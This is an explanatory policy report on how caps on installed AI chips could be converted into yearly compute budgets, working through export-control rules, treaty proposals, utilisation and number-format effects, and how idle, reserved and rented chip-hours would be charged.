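# Converting caps on installed AI chips into budgets of consumed FLOP-hours

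## Two ways to limit a state's computing power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on large numbers of specialised chips, so an international agreement could restrain it by limiting computing power. The agreement could limit either how many AI chips a state has installed or how much computing the state uses in a year. If a state owns every chip it uses and rents none out, one limit can be converted into the other by multiplication. Most of the difficulty comes from renting. A firm can rent chips in another country for a week or a year, and the two limits then differ in which state the computing counts towards and how much is counted.

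### Chips, training and running

An AI chip does arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, many at a time. Engineers call each one a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and rate a chip by how many it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that is the usual reference point, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Training a large model with 10²⁵ operations would take a single H100 about 320 years at full speed, so developers connect thousands of chips in a cluster and divide the work. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could finish the same run in about six days at full speed, but real runs take longer because the chips often have to wait for one another.

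A model acquires its abilities during training. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes the process. A model applies a long series of operations to the user's input, and numbers called weights set how heavily each operation's results count. Before training, the output is largely meaningless. Developers feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly evaluates the output and adjusts the weights, until the model does its tasks well.

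Inference, or running a model, means applying its trained weights to new input. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the total becomes large when millions of people or software agents send requests at once. Separate requests don't depend on each other, so an operator can spread them over many smaller sites, which is much harder with a training run.

### Stock and flow

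An installed cap limits the stock of chips a state may have in place at any moment. Inspectors could in principle check it by counting the chips in every data centre at one time. A consumption budget limits a flow, the amount of computing a state may use over an accounting period such as a year. The two differ in the same way as a power station's capacity in megawatts and the megawatt-hours its customers use. Under an installed cap, an idle chip counts the same as one that runs day and night. Under a consumption budget, the idle chip may use none of the budget, but inspectors cannot establish compliance in a single visit because someone has to record use throughout the period.

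The units follow the same division, and people mix them up constantly.

| Unit | Meaning | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation (a count) | – |
| FLOP/s | Operations per second (a rate) | 989 trillion at peak |
| H100-equivalent | Chips with the computing performance of one H100 | 1 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |
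| Chip-hour | One H100-equivalent held for one hour, whatever it does in that hour | 1 in each hour |
| FLOP-hour | One FLOP/s of capacity held for one hour | 989 trillion in each hour |

US export controls use TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and without the multiplication they would look twice as powerful. TPP does not account for how long a chip runs, so a limit in TPP is a limit on hardware, even if the rule that contains it also refers to a year.

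A FLOP-hour is the capacity to perform one floating-point operation per second, held for one hour. The name is confusing because a FLOP is a count of operations, while the quantity multiplied by hours is a rate. "FLOPS" adds to the confusion because it can mean either the rate or the plural of the count. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so holding one for an hour uses 989 trillion FLOP-hours. A reader who takes that figure for a number of operations is wrong by a factor of 3,600, because the chip can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A customer who reserves an H100 and leaves it idle still accrues 989 trillion FLOP-hours every hour, so a budget of "consumed FLOP-hours" is ambiguous until its drafters decide whether holding a chip counts as consuming it.

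### Chips in one country, users in another

A customer can use a chip remotely by sending data and code over the network and downloading the result. A trained model is a file of weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone who steals such a file can copy it and send it anywhere in the world instantly, and a paying customer can do the same with its own file. The chips therefore stay in the host state while the model goes to the renting state, whose firms or agencies paid for the hours.

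This trade is large. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said Malaysia was adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of that capacity was for American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

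For a long time, US export controls did not cover remote access to computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau concluded that the export regulations did not apply to supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud. The Bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. When it later tightened its chip controls, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company, even at an address outside China, but the company could still rent the same chips from a foreign owner without a licence.

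A cap on installed chips that counts them by location reproduces this gap. Every chip in the host state's data centres counts against the host's allowance, including those that only foreigners use. Chips that a state's firms rent abroad do not count against that state's own allowance, so a state that has reached its cap can still rent more abroad. The host has a reason to turn foreign customers away, or to charge them for the allowance they use up as well as for the computing.

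### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The *Framework*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer than any other American regulation to a worldwide system of installed caps. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could obtain chips more or less freely. The strict existing controls stayed in place for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The United States could double that allocation for governments that gave suitable security assurances.

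The allocation was a stock, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as a "cumulative maximum installed base". Chips stopped counting if they failed or if their owner moved them away or resold them. How heavily the chips were used did not affect the count. According to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, computing power that it licensed for a company without special status counted against the host country's allocation. Chips licensed this way in Malaysia would have counted against Malaysia's allocation whether the customer using them was a Malaysian bank or ByteDance.

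Companies could escape the national count by qualifying as "validated end users", which meant accepting security conditions. For them the rule kept separate accounts:

- A company with national validation had its own allocation in each country where it operated. This rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). Several such companies could build in the same country, so the national figure of 50,000 was never a ceiling on what might stand there.
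- A company with universal validation, open only to firms from the United States and its partners, had limits in shares of its own total. It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, and at most 7% in any single non-partner country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. With a million H100s, such a company could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, and more as its fleet grew.

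The rule let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, to any one buyer without a licence. This provision limited deliveries rather than use, although its annual limit makes it easy to mistake for a consumption budget. A buyer who took the full amount three years running would have had about 5,100 chips and could have run them for as long as they lasted.

The drafters saw the rental problem. A buyer in a partner country who used the main licence exception had to certify that it would not rent anyone outside the partner group enough computing to train one of the most advanced models. This condition restricted what the owner did with its chips, but did not count rented computing toward the renting state's total. It also did not cover smaller rentals or ordinary access to finished models over the internet. The Bureau imposed no new restrictions on such access because its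 strategy concerned "the physical locations of model weights and large clusters".

The Bureau never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it formally removed it in November 2026.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The regulation that removed it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts renting by controlling chip exports. Filed on 16 November and in force from 19 November, it requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The Bureau's stated aim, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American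 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by computing in third countries.

The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the data centre bought its chips for other customers and later begins to serve Chinese customers on this scale. Those that began doing so before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

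So whether the control applies now depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the chips are. Location still matters for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which now need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. But "significant volume" is still an amount of hardware. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that operators have linked to work as a unit. That is about 760 H100s.

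A threshold in TPP does not depend on how long the chips are used. Chinese customers could rent 700 H100s at one site for a full year, using 6.1 million chip-hours, and stay below the threshold, but renting 800 for a single day would exceed it with only 19,200 chip-hours. They could also rent 700 at each of ten unlinked sites, since the rule sets no total for China. The Bureau does not need a total, because its purpose is to make large rentals go through a licensing officer, but a treaty that gives each state an allowance needs both a total and a way to count rentals towards it.

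### State R

In a hypothetical case, State R has accepted an installed cap of 20,000 H100-equivalents, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The cap equals about 316 million TPP, two-fifths of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country. State R's chips achieve 40% utilisation, meaning they perform 40% of the operations they could at their peak rate.

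State R installs 20,000 chips, the most its cap allows. One of its firms then rents 20,000 H100s in a neighbouring state for 30 days. During those 30 days, State R's firms can use 40,000 chips, but inspectors who count chips on its territory still find 20,000 and report full compliance.

The parties could close this gap by counting rented chips against the renting state's cap, much as the Bureau now looks to the customer's headquarters. They would still have to decide how many chips a 30-day rental counts as. If they use the year's peak, it counts as 20,000, the same as a permanent purchase, and State R has broken its cap. If they use the average over the year, it counts as about 1,640. If they count once a year, on 31 December, it probably counts as none. All three are defensible readings of "installed", and they differ only in how they treat time, which a cap on a stock leaves out.

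Measured in chip-hours, the rental has a single value of 14.4 million (20,000 chips for 720 hours). The parties can compare that with the 175.2 million chip-hours available in a year from State R's own 20,000 chips, and with a peak rate and a utilisation figure they can express both in operations. But this calculation counts every hour of every installed chip as an hour of computing, and no data centre uses its hardware that fully.

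## From chip count to operations

State R's cap can be converted into a yearly number of operations by multiplying a few factors. Most of them come from an inventory, a calendar and the chip's data sheet. The other two are the share of hours in which the chips are usable and the share of their peak rate that they reach while running. Both depend on who runs the chips and how well, and most of the disagreement over a budget would be about these two factors.

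### The formula

AI developers in the European Union already do this calculation for single models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so developers have to know which side of the line theirs is on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on estimating the number. One of its two methods starts from the hardware:

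C = N × L × H × U

The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which the developer uses them, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation over that time. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training a language model took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

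A budget for a state needs a wider count. The guidelines leave out computing that did not add to the model's abilities, such as safety evaluations and exploratory research, and they have no reason to include the computing that serves users afterwards. All of that keeps chips busy, so it belongs in a state's total. The time also has a different meaning. A training run starts when the developer begins to use the chips, but a state's year starts on a fixed date whether or not the chips are working, so the formula needs a further factor for availability:

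operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak rate × availability × utilisation

The table multiplies State R's figures one at a time, with availability set at 100% for now.

| Factor | Value for State R | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 20,000 H100-equivalents |
| Hours in the year | 8,760 | 175.2 million chip-hours |
| Peak rate | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1.73 × 10²³ FLOP-hours |
| Seconds in an hour | 3,600 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
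| Availability | 100% | 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Utilisation | 40% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations |

A treaty could stop at the second, third or last line and still have a legitimate consumption budget. The second and third lines measure capacity held over time, and only the last estimates the operations the chips performed.

### Utilisation and availability

Chips run well below their peak rate even in a healthy cluster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, attributes this to limits on how fast a chip can move data through its memory and to calculations that have to wait for the results of others. Training a language model typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak.

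Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, allows a rough check of State R's 40%. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 H100s, and a detailed calculation puts the training at 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations. At the full 16-bit rate, that would take 29 days. Training runs for the most advanced models usually last two to four months. If Meta's did too, its cluster averaged between 24% and 48% of its peak, a range that includes State R's figure.

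An average of this kind covers every hour from the first day to the last, including time lost to repairs, so it already equals utilisation multiplied by availability. Drafters who use such an average and then deduct a share for breakdowns would subtract the same lost hours twice. Suppose State R's chips are available 90% of the time and reach 40% of their peak while working. They then perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Deducting the 10% a second time would lower the estimate to 2.0 × 10²⁶, a difference equal to the output of about 1,800 chips running without interruption for a year at 40% of peak.

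Utilisation matters much more. At 20%, State R's chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year, and at 60% they would perform 3.7 × 10²⁶. The drafters have to pick a figure before they know how well State R will run its chips, and any error becomes an allowance of extra chips or a shortage of them. With a budget based on 40%, three outcomes are possible:

- If State R really averages 40%, its own 20,000 chips use up the budget exactly.
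- If it averages 20%, its own chips use half, and it can rent another 20,000 abroad for the whole year at the same utilisation.
- If it averages 60%, the budget runs out after eight months with all its chips running.

A higher assumed utilization rate gives a larger budget. State R's negotiators would therefore argue that modern clusters run at 60%, and its rivals would point to clusters that run at 20%. Awkwardly, the state that uses its own chips least efficiently also has the most budget left for renting compute.

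The European Commission lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. An estimate that assumes 40% utilisation stays within that margin if the true figure is between 28% and 52%. This margin is sensible for a threshold that triggers paperwork, especially when developers have to make the estimate before training is complete, but it would be far too loose for a budget. State R would have a strong incentive to underreport, and within that margin it could report 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations while performing 3.2 × 10²⁶, an excess equivalent to 6,000 undeclared chips running all year.

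The guidelines' second method could narrow the margin because it calculates operations from the model, not the hardware. For a common type of language model, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters (mostly weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

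Comparing the two methods could expose a false declaration, although they do not agree closely even when nobody is cheating. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison by the research group Epoch AI in which 23 pairs of estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, give or take 0.68. They recommend that developers use both methods and average the results. Applying the second method to a state's total consumption would also require a list of every model its firms trained or ran and how much text each one processed, which few states would give to a rival.

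### Budgets in chip-hours and in operations

The parties need to account for utilisation only if they want a budget in operations. They can leave it out by writing the budget as 175.2 million chip-hours.

The two versions allow the same number of operations on the day of signature, but they differ once State R's utilisation changes. If its engineers raise utilisation from 40% to 50%, the chip-hour budget allows 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations a year, a quarter more than before. The operations budget still allows 2.5 × 10²⁶, which State R reaches after 292 days with all its chips running. If utilisation falls to 30%, perhaps because the firms switch to work that suits the chips less well, the chip-hour budget allows only 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the operations budget, State R could make up the shortfall by renting about 6,700 chips for the year.

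Chip-hours preserve the effect of an installed cap more closely than operations do. The cap allowed engineers to get more operations out of the same 20,000 chips. A budget in operations limits those gains, so it becomes stricter over time relative to the cap it replaced. Some parties may want that, and they can also compare a budget in operations directly with the thresholds for single models.

The treaty could set the budget at 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations and charge every chip-hour at a fixed 40% utilisation, regardless of what the chip actually did. This would in effect be a chip-hour budget. The 40% is used both to set the budget and to charge against it, so it cancels out. State R would get 175.2 million chip-hours whatever percentage the negotiators agreed on.

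A true operations budget also has to define which operations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The European Commission lets developers leave these repeated operations out of the total they declare. A developer who repeats the whole forward pass performs about eight operations per parameter and token but can report six, so a counter on the chip would show a third more than the declaration even when both are correct. Utilisation is ambiguous in the same way, because engineers usually calculate it from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, which repeated operations do not raise.

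### Shorter numbers, more operations

An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. Its TPP is 15,824 at either precision (989 × 16 or 1,978 × 8). If State R's developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, an inspector who adds up TPP will find no change, but the number of operations the chips can perform in a year at 40% utilisation doubles to 5.0 × 10²⁶.

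The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Under a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations counted this way, State R would have to stop after six months if it did everything in 8-bit. There is a good argument for counting this way. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If the same is true of 8-bit training, switching to 8-bit gives State R nearly twice as much useful training from the same chips, and equal counting deducts that extra training from its budget.

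The argument cannot hold as numbers get ever shorter, and Erben and colleagues themselves depart from it for some experimental networks that use weights of about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. They suggest that the six in the training formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these networks. They derive this figure from the energy the operations use, so it weights operations rather than counting them. If a budget applied that discount, a state could train such a network on about 38 times as much text.

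Another rule comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The rule uses the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to bit length, 10²⁴ 8-bit operations still count as 10²⁴, and 10²⁴ 32-bit operations count as 2 × 10²⁴.

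The parties have to apply whichever rule they choose both when they set the budget and when they charge consumption against it. When jobs in different formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the shortest format, which may overstate the total. That caution is reasonable for a single model. But if the parties derived State R's budget from the 16-bit rate and then charged all its chips at the 8-bit rate, State R could keep only 10,000 of its 20,000 chips running.

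A chip-hour budget avoids the accounting problem because it is set in hours, which don't depend on the format. But it also leaves out the doubling, as the installed cap does.

### Adding up different chips

Few states would own only H100s, so the usual solution is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents by its peak rate. In the guidelines' worked example, the A100, an older Nvidia chip, runs at about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.30 of an H100. State R could fill its cap with 17,000 H100s and 9,890 A100s, which together make 20,000 H100-equivalents.

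The European Commission does the same job by averaging the chip types' peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. State R's 26,890 chips average 736 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplying the two gives the same total as 20,000 H100s. This works as long as all the chips run for the same hours. If State R switched off its A100s for half the year, multiplying the chips' total running hours by the average rate would give 143 million chip-hours instead of the correct 162 million, because the average gives the A100s too much weight in the half-year when they were off. Applying the formula to each half-year separately, as the guidelines require, removes the error, as does keeping a separate account for each type of chip.

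The exchange rate also depends on the number format. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but gains no speed at 8 bits is worth one H100 for 16-bit jobs and half of one for 8-bit jobs. A treaty can avoid repeated recalculation by fixing a single format for the exchange rate, though this is somewhat unfair to the owners of older chips.

A chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues define H100-equivalents by speed alone because they think speed matters most, but they add a memory test for clusters. A group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, falls under monitoring even if its arithmetic is slower than that of 16 H100s. The test is meant to stop developers from spreading an illegal training run over many small clusters. A consumption budget in operations has no equivalent test.

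### Proposals that pair a total with a rate

Some proposals for AI treaties already limit both the total number of operations and the rate. These proposals are a useful test of the method because dividing the total by the rate gives the time it takes to reach the total at the highest permitted rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. The totals above which training would be illegal range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Each total applies to a single model or training run, so none is a budget for a state.

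| Proposal | Total (operations) | Rate | Time at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, cap | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 116 days |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 2.0 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10²² | 16 H100s | 7.3 days |

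The first pair comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building superintelligence. The 116 days are the total cap divided by the rate cap. A legal training run could be shorter, because the total covers everything that goes into a model's output, including its training, but the rate cap applies only to the speed at which a finished model produces output. A developer with 500,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could train at about twice the capped rate and reach 10²⁷ operations in 58 days without breaking the rate cap.

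The number of chips a FLOP/s cap allows also depends on whether the cap counts the operations chips could perform at their peak or those they actually perform. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation that goes into an output divided by the time taken to produce it, which counts operations performed. Under that definition, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 253,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. But he also equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, very roughly, with 1,000 H100s, which is correct only if they run at their peak. If the cap counts peak performance, it would allow about 101,000 H100s.

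The figures for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Its totals are the same as Aguirre's, but its rates are one-tenth as high, so reaching each total at the corresponding rate takes ten times as long.

The MIRI draft limits hardware to enforce its limit on operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, on the reasoning that an illegal run on so few chips would take too long. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴.

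Scher and colleagues calculate times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume 8-bit numbers, which double the rate, and 50% utilisation, which raises it by another quarter, so their cluster is 2.5 times as fast. Their times match those in the table because 8-bit operations at 50% utilisation run at the same rate as 16-bit operations at full utilisation. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, so a limit that depends on an illegal run being too slow has to allow for the faster rate.

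The draft is weaker on models that already existed when the treaty took effect. It bans further training of these models above 10²³ operations, but an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days on the faster assumptions, or in about six months on the slower ones.

With all 20,000 chips running at 40% utilisation, State R would pass the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 35 hours. It could repeat that run about 250 times a year before it used up a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

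## Idle, spare and reserved chips

These totals are based on State R's chips running every hour of the year. In practice, some chips are broken, some have no customer, and some are held for a job that has not started. A consumption budget needs a rule for each kind of idle hour, because someone could have used a chip undetected during any hour missing from the accounts.

### The site balance

At every data centre, the account has to add up to the hours that the installed chips could have worked:

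installed chip-hours = host's own use + each renter's use + reserved but unused + unrented + out of service

Suppose a data centre in a neighbouring state has 50,000 H100s. Over 1,000 hours, about six weeks, there are 50 million chip-hours to account for. State R reserves 30,000 of the chips for the whole period and runs jobs on them for 700 hours.

| Line | What it covers | Chip-hours (millions) |
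|---|---|---|
| Host's own use | Jobs of the host state's firms and agencies | 8 |
| State R's use | Jobs on 30,000 chips for 700 hours | 21 |
| Another renter's use | Jobs of a firm from a third state | 5 |
| Reserved but unused | State R's 30,000 chips in the other 300 hours | 9 |
| Unrented | Working chips that nobody has booked | 4 |
| Out of service | Chips under repair or not yet switched on | 3 |
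| Total | 50,000 chips for 1,000 hours | 50 |

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish a breakdown of their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check it. The proposal's category of idle computing includes hot spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A treaty would have to list these separately, because some of the chips could start work much sooner than others.

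A hot spare is a working chip that the operator keeps powered and ready to replace one that fails. It can take over within minutes, so it isn't out of service. Spares in State R's reservation count as reserved but unused, while spares that the operator keeps for all its customers count as unrented. Downtime counts as out of service, from the moment a fault stops the chip until it can work again. A chip waiting for data in the middle of a job is still in use, but the lost time lowers its utilisation. New racks are out of service until the operator has tested them and switched them on. Racks still in a warehouse are not in any data centre's account, so the parties would have to treat the warehouse as a separate site to count them.

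The balance is useful because its total comes from counting the chips, not from anyone's report of how they were used. If the lines add up to only 48 million chip-hours, two million are missing. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the threshold above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run. Larsen and Dean's blog version of the proposal gives the general reason for full accounting, which is that a company could ignore a restriction on some of its computing and then hide or misreport that part.

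A dishonest host would fill the gap with a false entry. If it listed extra hours under State R's name, inspectors would find them by comparing the two states' accounts, but no customer has records that could contradict an entry under "out of service".

### Three ways to charge for a reservation

The parties could debit State R's budget for the chips it reserved, the time its jobs occupied them, or the operations the chips performed. Operations are easiest to compare with the other two measures when expressed in full-rate hours. One full-rate hour is the work an H100 does in an hour at its peak rate.

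| Rule | Calculation | Charge | Share of State R's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | 30,000 × 1,000 | 30 million chip-hours | 17% of 175.2 million |
| Occupied time | 30,000 × 700 | 21 million chip-hours | 12% of 175.2 million |
| Operations | 21 million × 40% | 8.4 million full-rate hours | 12% of 70.1 million |

The operations charge gives State R no advantage, because the same 40% applies to the budget. If drafters mixed the units and deducted 8.4 million from 175.2 million, they would charge State R less than 5% of its budget. State R could then do two and a half times as much computing as its chip cap allowed.

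Under the reservation rule, nine million chip-hours that State R never uses count against its budget. State R therefore has good reason to book only what it needs, hand chips back early and run them well, since an hour counts the same however much work the chip does. Inspectors need little more than the contract, which lists the number of chips and the dates. The drawback is that the rule counts computing that never happened and treats a spare chip the same as a working one.

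Charging by occupied time lets a state hoard idle chips without using any of its budget. State R could reserve 60,000 chips, keep half of them for emergencies and still use the same 21 million of its budget. It would still pay rent on the extra chips, but a government that wanted computing power at short notice might consider the rent worth paying. Like the reservation rule, this rule rewards efficient code once a job is running, because a job that finishes sooner uses less of the budget.

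Under the operations rule, hoarding chips also uses none of the budget, and running them slowly uses no more than running them efficiently. A job that keeps 60,000 chips busy at 20% utilisation uses as much of the budget per hour as one that keeps 30,000 busy at 40%. State R gains only from code that needs fewer operations to reach the same result. The wasted chip time does no harm if the treaty is meant to limit only operations. If the parties also want to restrain the build-up of hardware, the drawback is that states could use far more chips than they need without using more of their budget.

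The reservation rule is closest to the installed cap that the budget replaces, because both count idle chips. But if the rule also applied to domestic chips, State R's own 20,000 chips would use up its entire budget of 175.2 million chip-hours whether they ran or not, and the reservation abroad would put it 17% over. If the parties counted occupied time instead, and State R's own chips were busy for 80% of the year, they would use 140.2 million chip-hours and leave 35 million, more than enough for the 21 million that the rental would use. The parties could also count rentals by reservation and domestic chips by occupied time, but computing abroad would then use more of the budget than the same computing at home, so they should do this only if they want that difference.

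### Charging each hour once

To avoid charging host and renter for the same hour, the parties can assign each line of the balance to one state. Under the reservation rule, State R is charged for the 21 million chip-hours it used and the nine million it left unused. The third state is charged for five million. The host is charged for its own eight million and the four million unrented. It is also charged for the three million out of service, unless it can prove that those chips could not run. The lines total 50 million chip-hours.

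Under the other two rules, 16 million chip-hours count against no one's budget, because nobody ran a job in them. They still have to appear in the balance, or the host could hide real work among them. The parties could also count the nine million that State R left unused against the host's budget, and the host would then probably write contracts requiring customers to return idle chips. If State R sublets its chips for some of the 300 idle hours, those hours are counted under the new customer instead.

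Double counting is harder to avoid when State R has a consumption budget but the host still has an installed cap. All 30,000 chips then count against the host's cap, while their use also counts against State R's budget. The host could deduct about 3,400 chips from its count, the equivalent of 30 million chip-hours spread over a year. Inspectors would then find more chips on its territory than the cap allows and would need the rental records to explain the difference.

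### How supercomputing centres charge

Public supercomputing centres have long had to account for idle hardware, though on a smaller scale. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre for scientific research, gives each project an allowance of node-hours, a node being one server. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* explains that a job is charged for the resources it made unavailable to others. A job that receives 100 nodes and runs on only one is therefore charged for all 100, but if it finishes early, it is charged only for the time it took. Similarly, *Managing your allocation*, from the US atmospheric research centre NCAR, says that a job asking for 18 processor cores on each of two exclusive nodes is charged for all 256 cores on them.

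For scheduled reservations, NERSC charges for the whole period, including gaps between jobs and time spent restarting nodes. The charge stops if the project gives the nodes back. NERSC's *Reservations* gives the example of a project that books two nodes for five hours, cancels at the end of the third hour and is charged for six node-hours. Under the same rule, State R would be charged for 30 million chip-hours if its 300 idle hours fell between jobs, but for 21 million if it finished after 700 hours and released the chips.

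The better argument for charging State R is that it could have used the chips at any moment. NERSC charges for idle reservations because they deprive other scientists of computing time. That reason does not apply to a treaty meant to restrain computing, because idle chips do not undermine that aim.

Some of the centre's discounts would be harmful in a treaty. NERSC counts only half the usage of ordinary jobs on 128 or more GPU nodes. Under the same rule, State R's 30,000-chip job would use up its budget at half the normal rate, even though this is the kind of concentrated computing that worries the other parties. NERSC also lets projects that have used up their allowance keep running at the lowest priority, without counting the extra usage. That is a sensible way to keep a machine busy, but if a state could do the same, its budget would not limit its computing whenever chips were idle.

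A treaty should also be stricter about faults than computing centres are, and give credit only for the time when the chips were out of service. LCRC, a computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, does not charge for the time when a system error crashes a program. Argonne's larger facility, ALCF, expects users to save their progress regularly, so according to its *Refund Policy* it typically refunds at most four hours. If a fault destroyed ten hours of State R's work on 30,000 chips, a refund on those terms would cover 120,000 of the 300,000 chip-hours. But the chips did run for those ten hours, and inspectors could hardly confirm that State R had kept no copy of the results.

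### Taking back unused time

Supercomputing centres also withdraw allowances that projects are slow to use. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* reports that on 1 October 2024, 23.9% of projects had used at least 90% of their initial GPU award, while only 39.7% were on pace to use that much by the end of the year. NERSC returns some of the slow projects' time to a reserve, and programme managers can give it to other projects.

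Under its *Resource Allocation Reductions* policy, the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) cuts a project's allocation if its use falls too far below its own plan, checking after each of the first three quarters. A project that has used more than 70% of the planned amount loses nothing, and one that has used less than 20% loses 80% of that amount. If State R had planned 43.8 million chip-hours for its first quarter and used 15 million, or 34%, it would lose 55% of the planned amount, about 24 million chip-hours.

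Other programmes take back a share of the unused balance. *Allocation Reduction Information*, from ASCR, the Energy Department office that funds scientific computing, halves the unused balance on 1 March 2027 for projects in one programme that have used less than a quarter of their time. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* allows a cut of up to 75% on 1 September for projects under another programme that have used less than a tenth of theirs.

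A treaty that copied these policies would encourage states to compute more. States with unused hours would have a reason to run pointless jobs before the cut-off date, and passing hours on to other states would push total consumption towards the limit. If the parties want to withdraw unused hours, they should cancel them rather than pass them on. That would at least keep a state from saving most of its budget for the last few weeks of the year.

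### Idle chips as a reserve

Idle chips don't count against a budget that measures occupied time or operations, so a state can keep as many as it likes. State R could own 100,000 chips, run each for a fifth of the year and still use only 175.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days on all 100,000 chips, compared with 146 days on 20,000. If State R abandoned the treaty, it could compute at five times the rate its old cap allowed as soon as it switched all its chips on.

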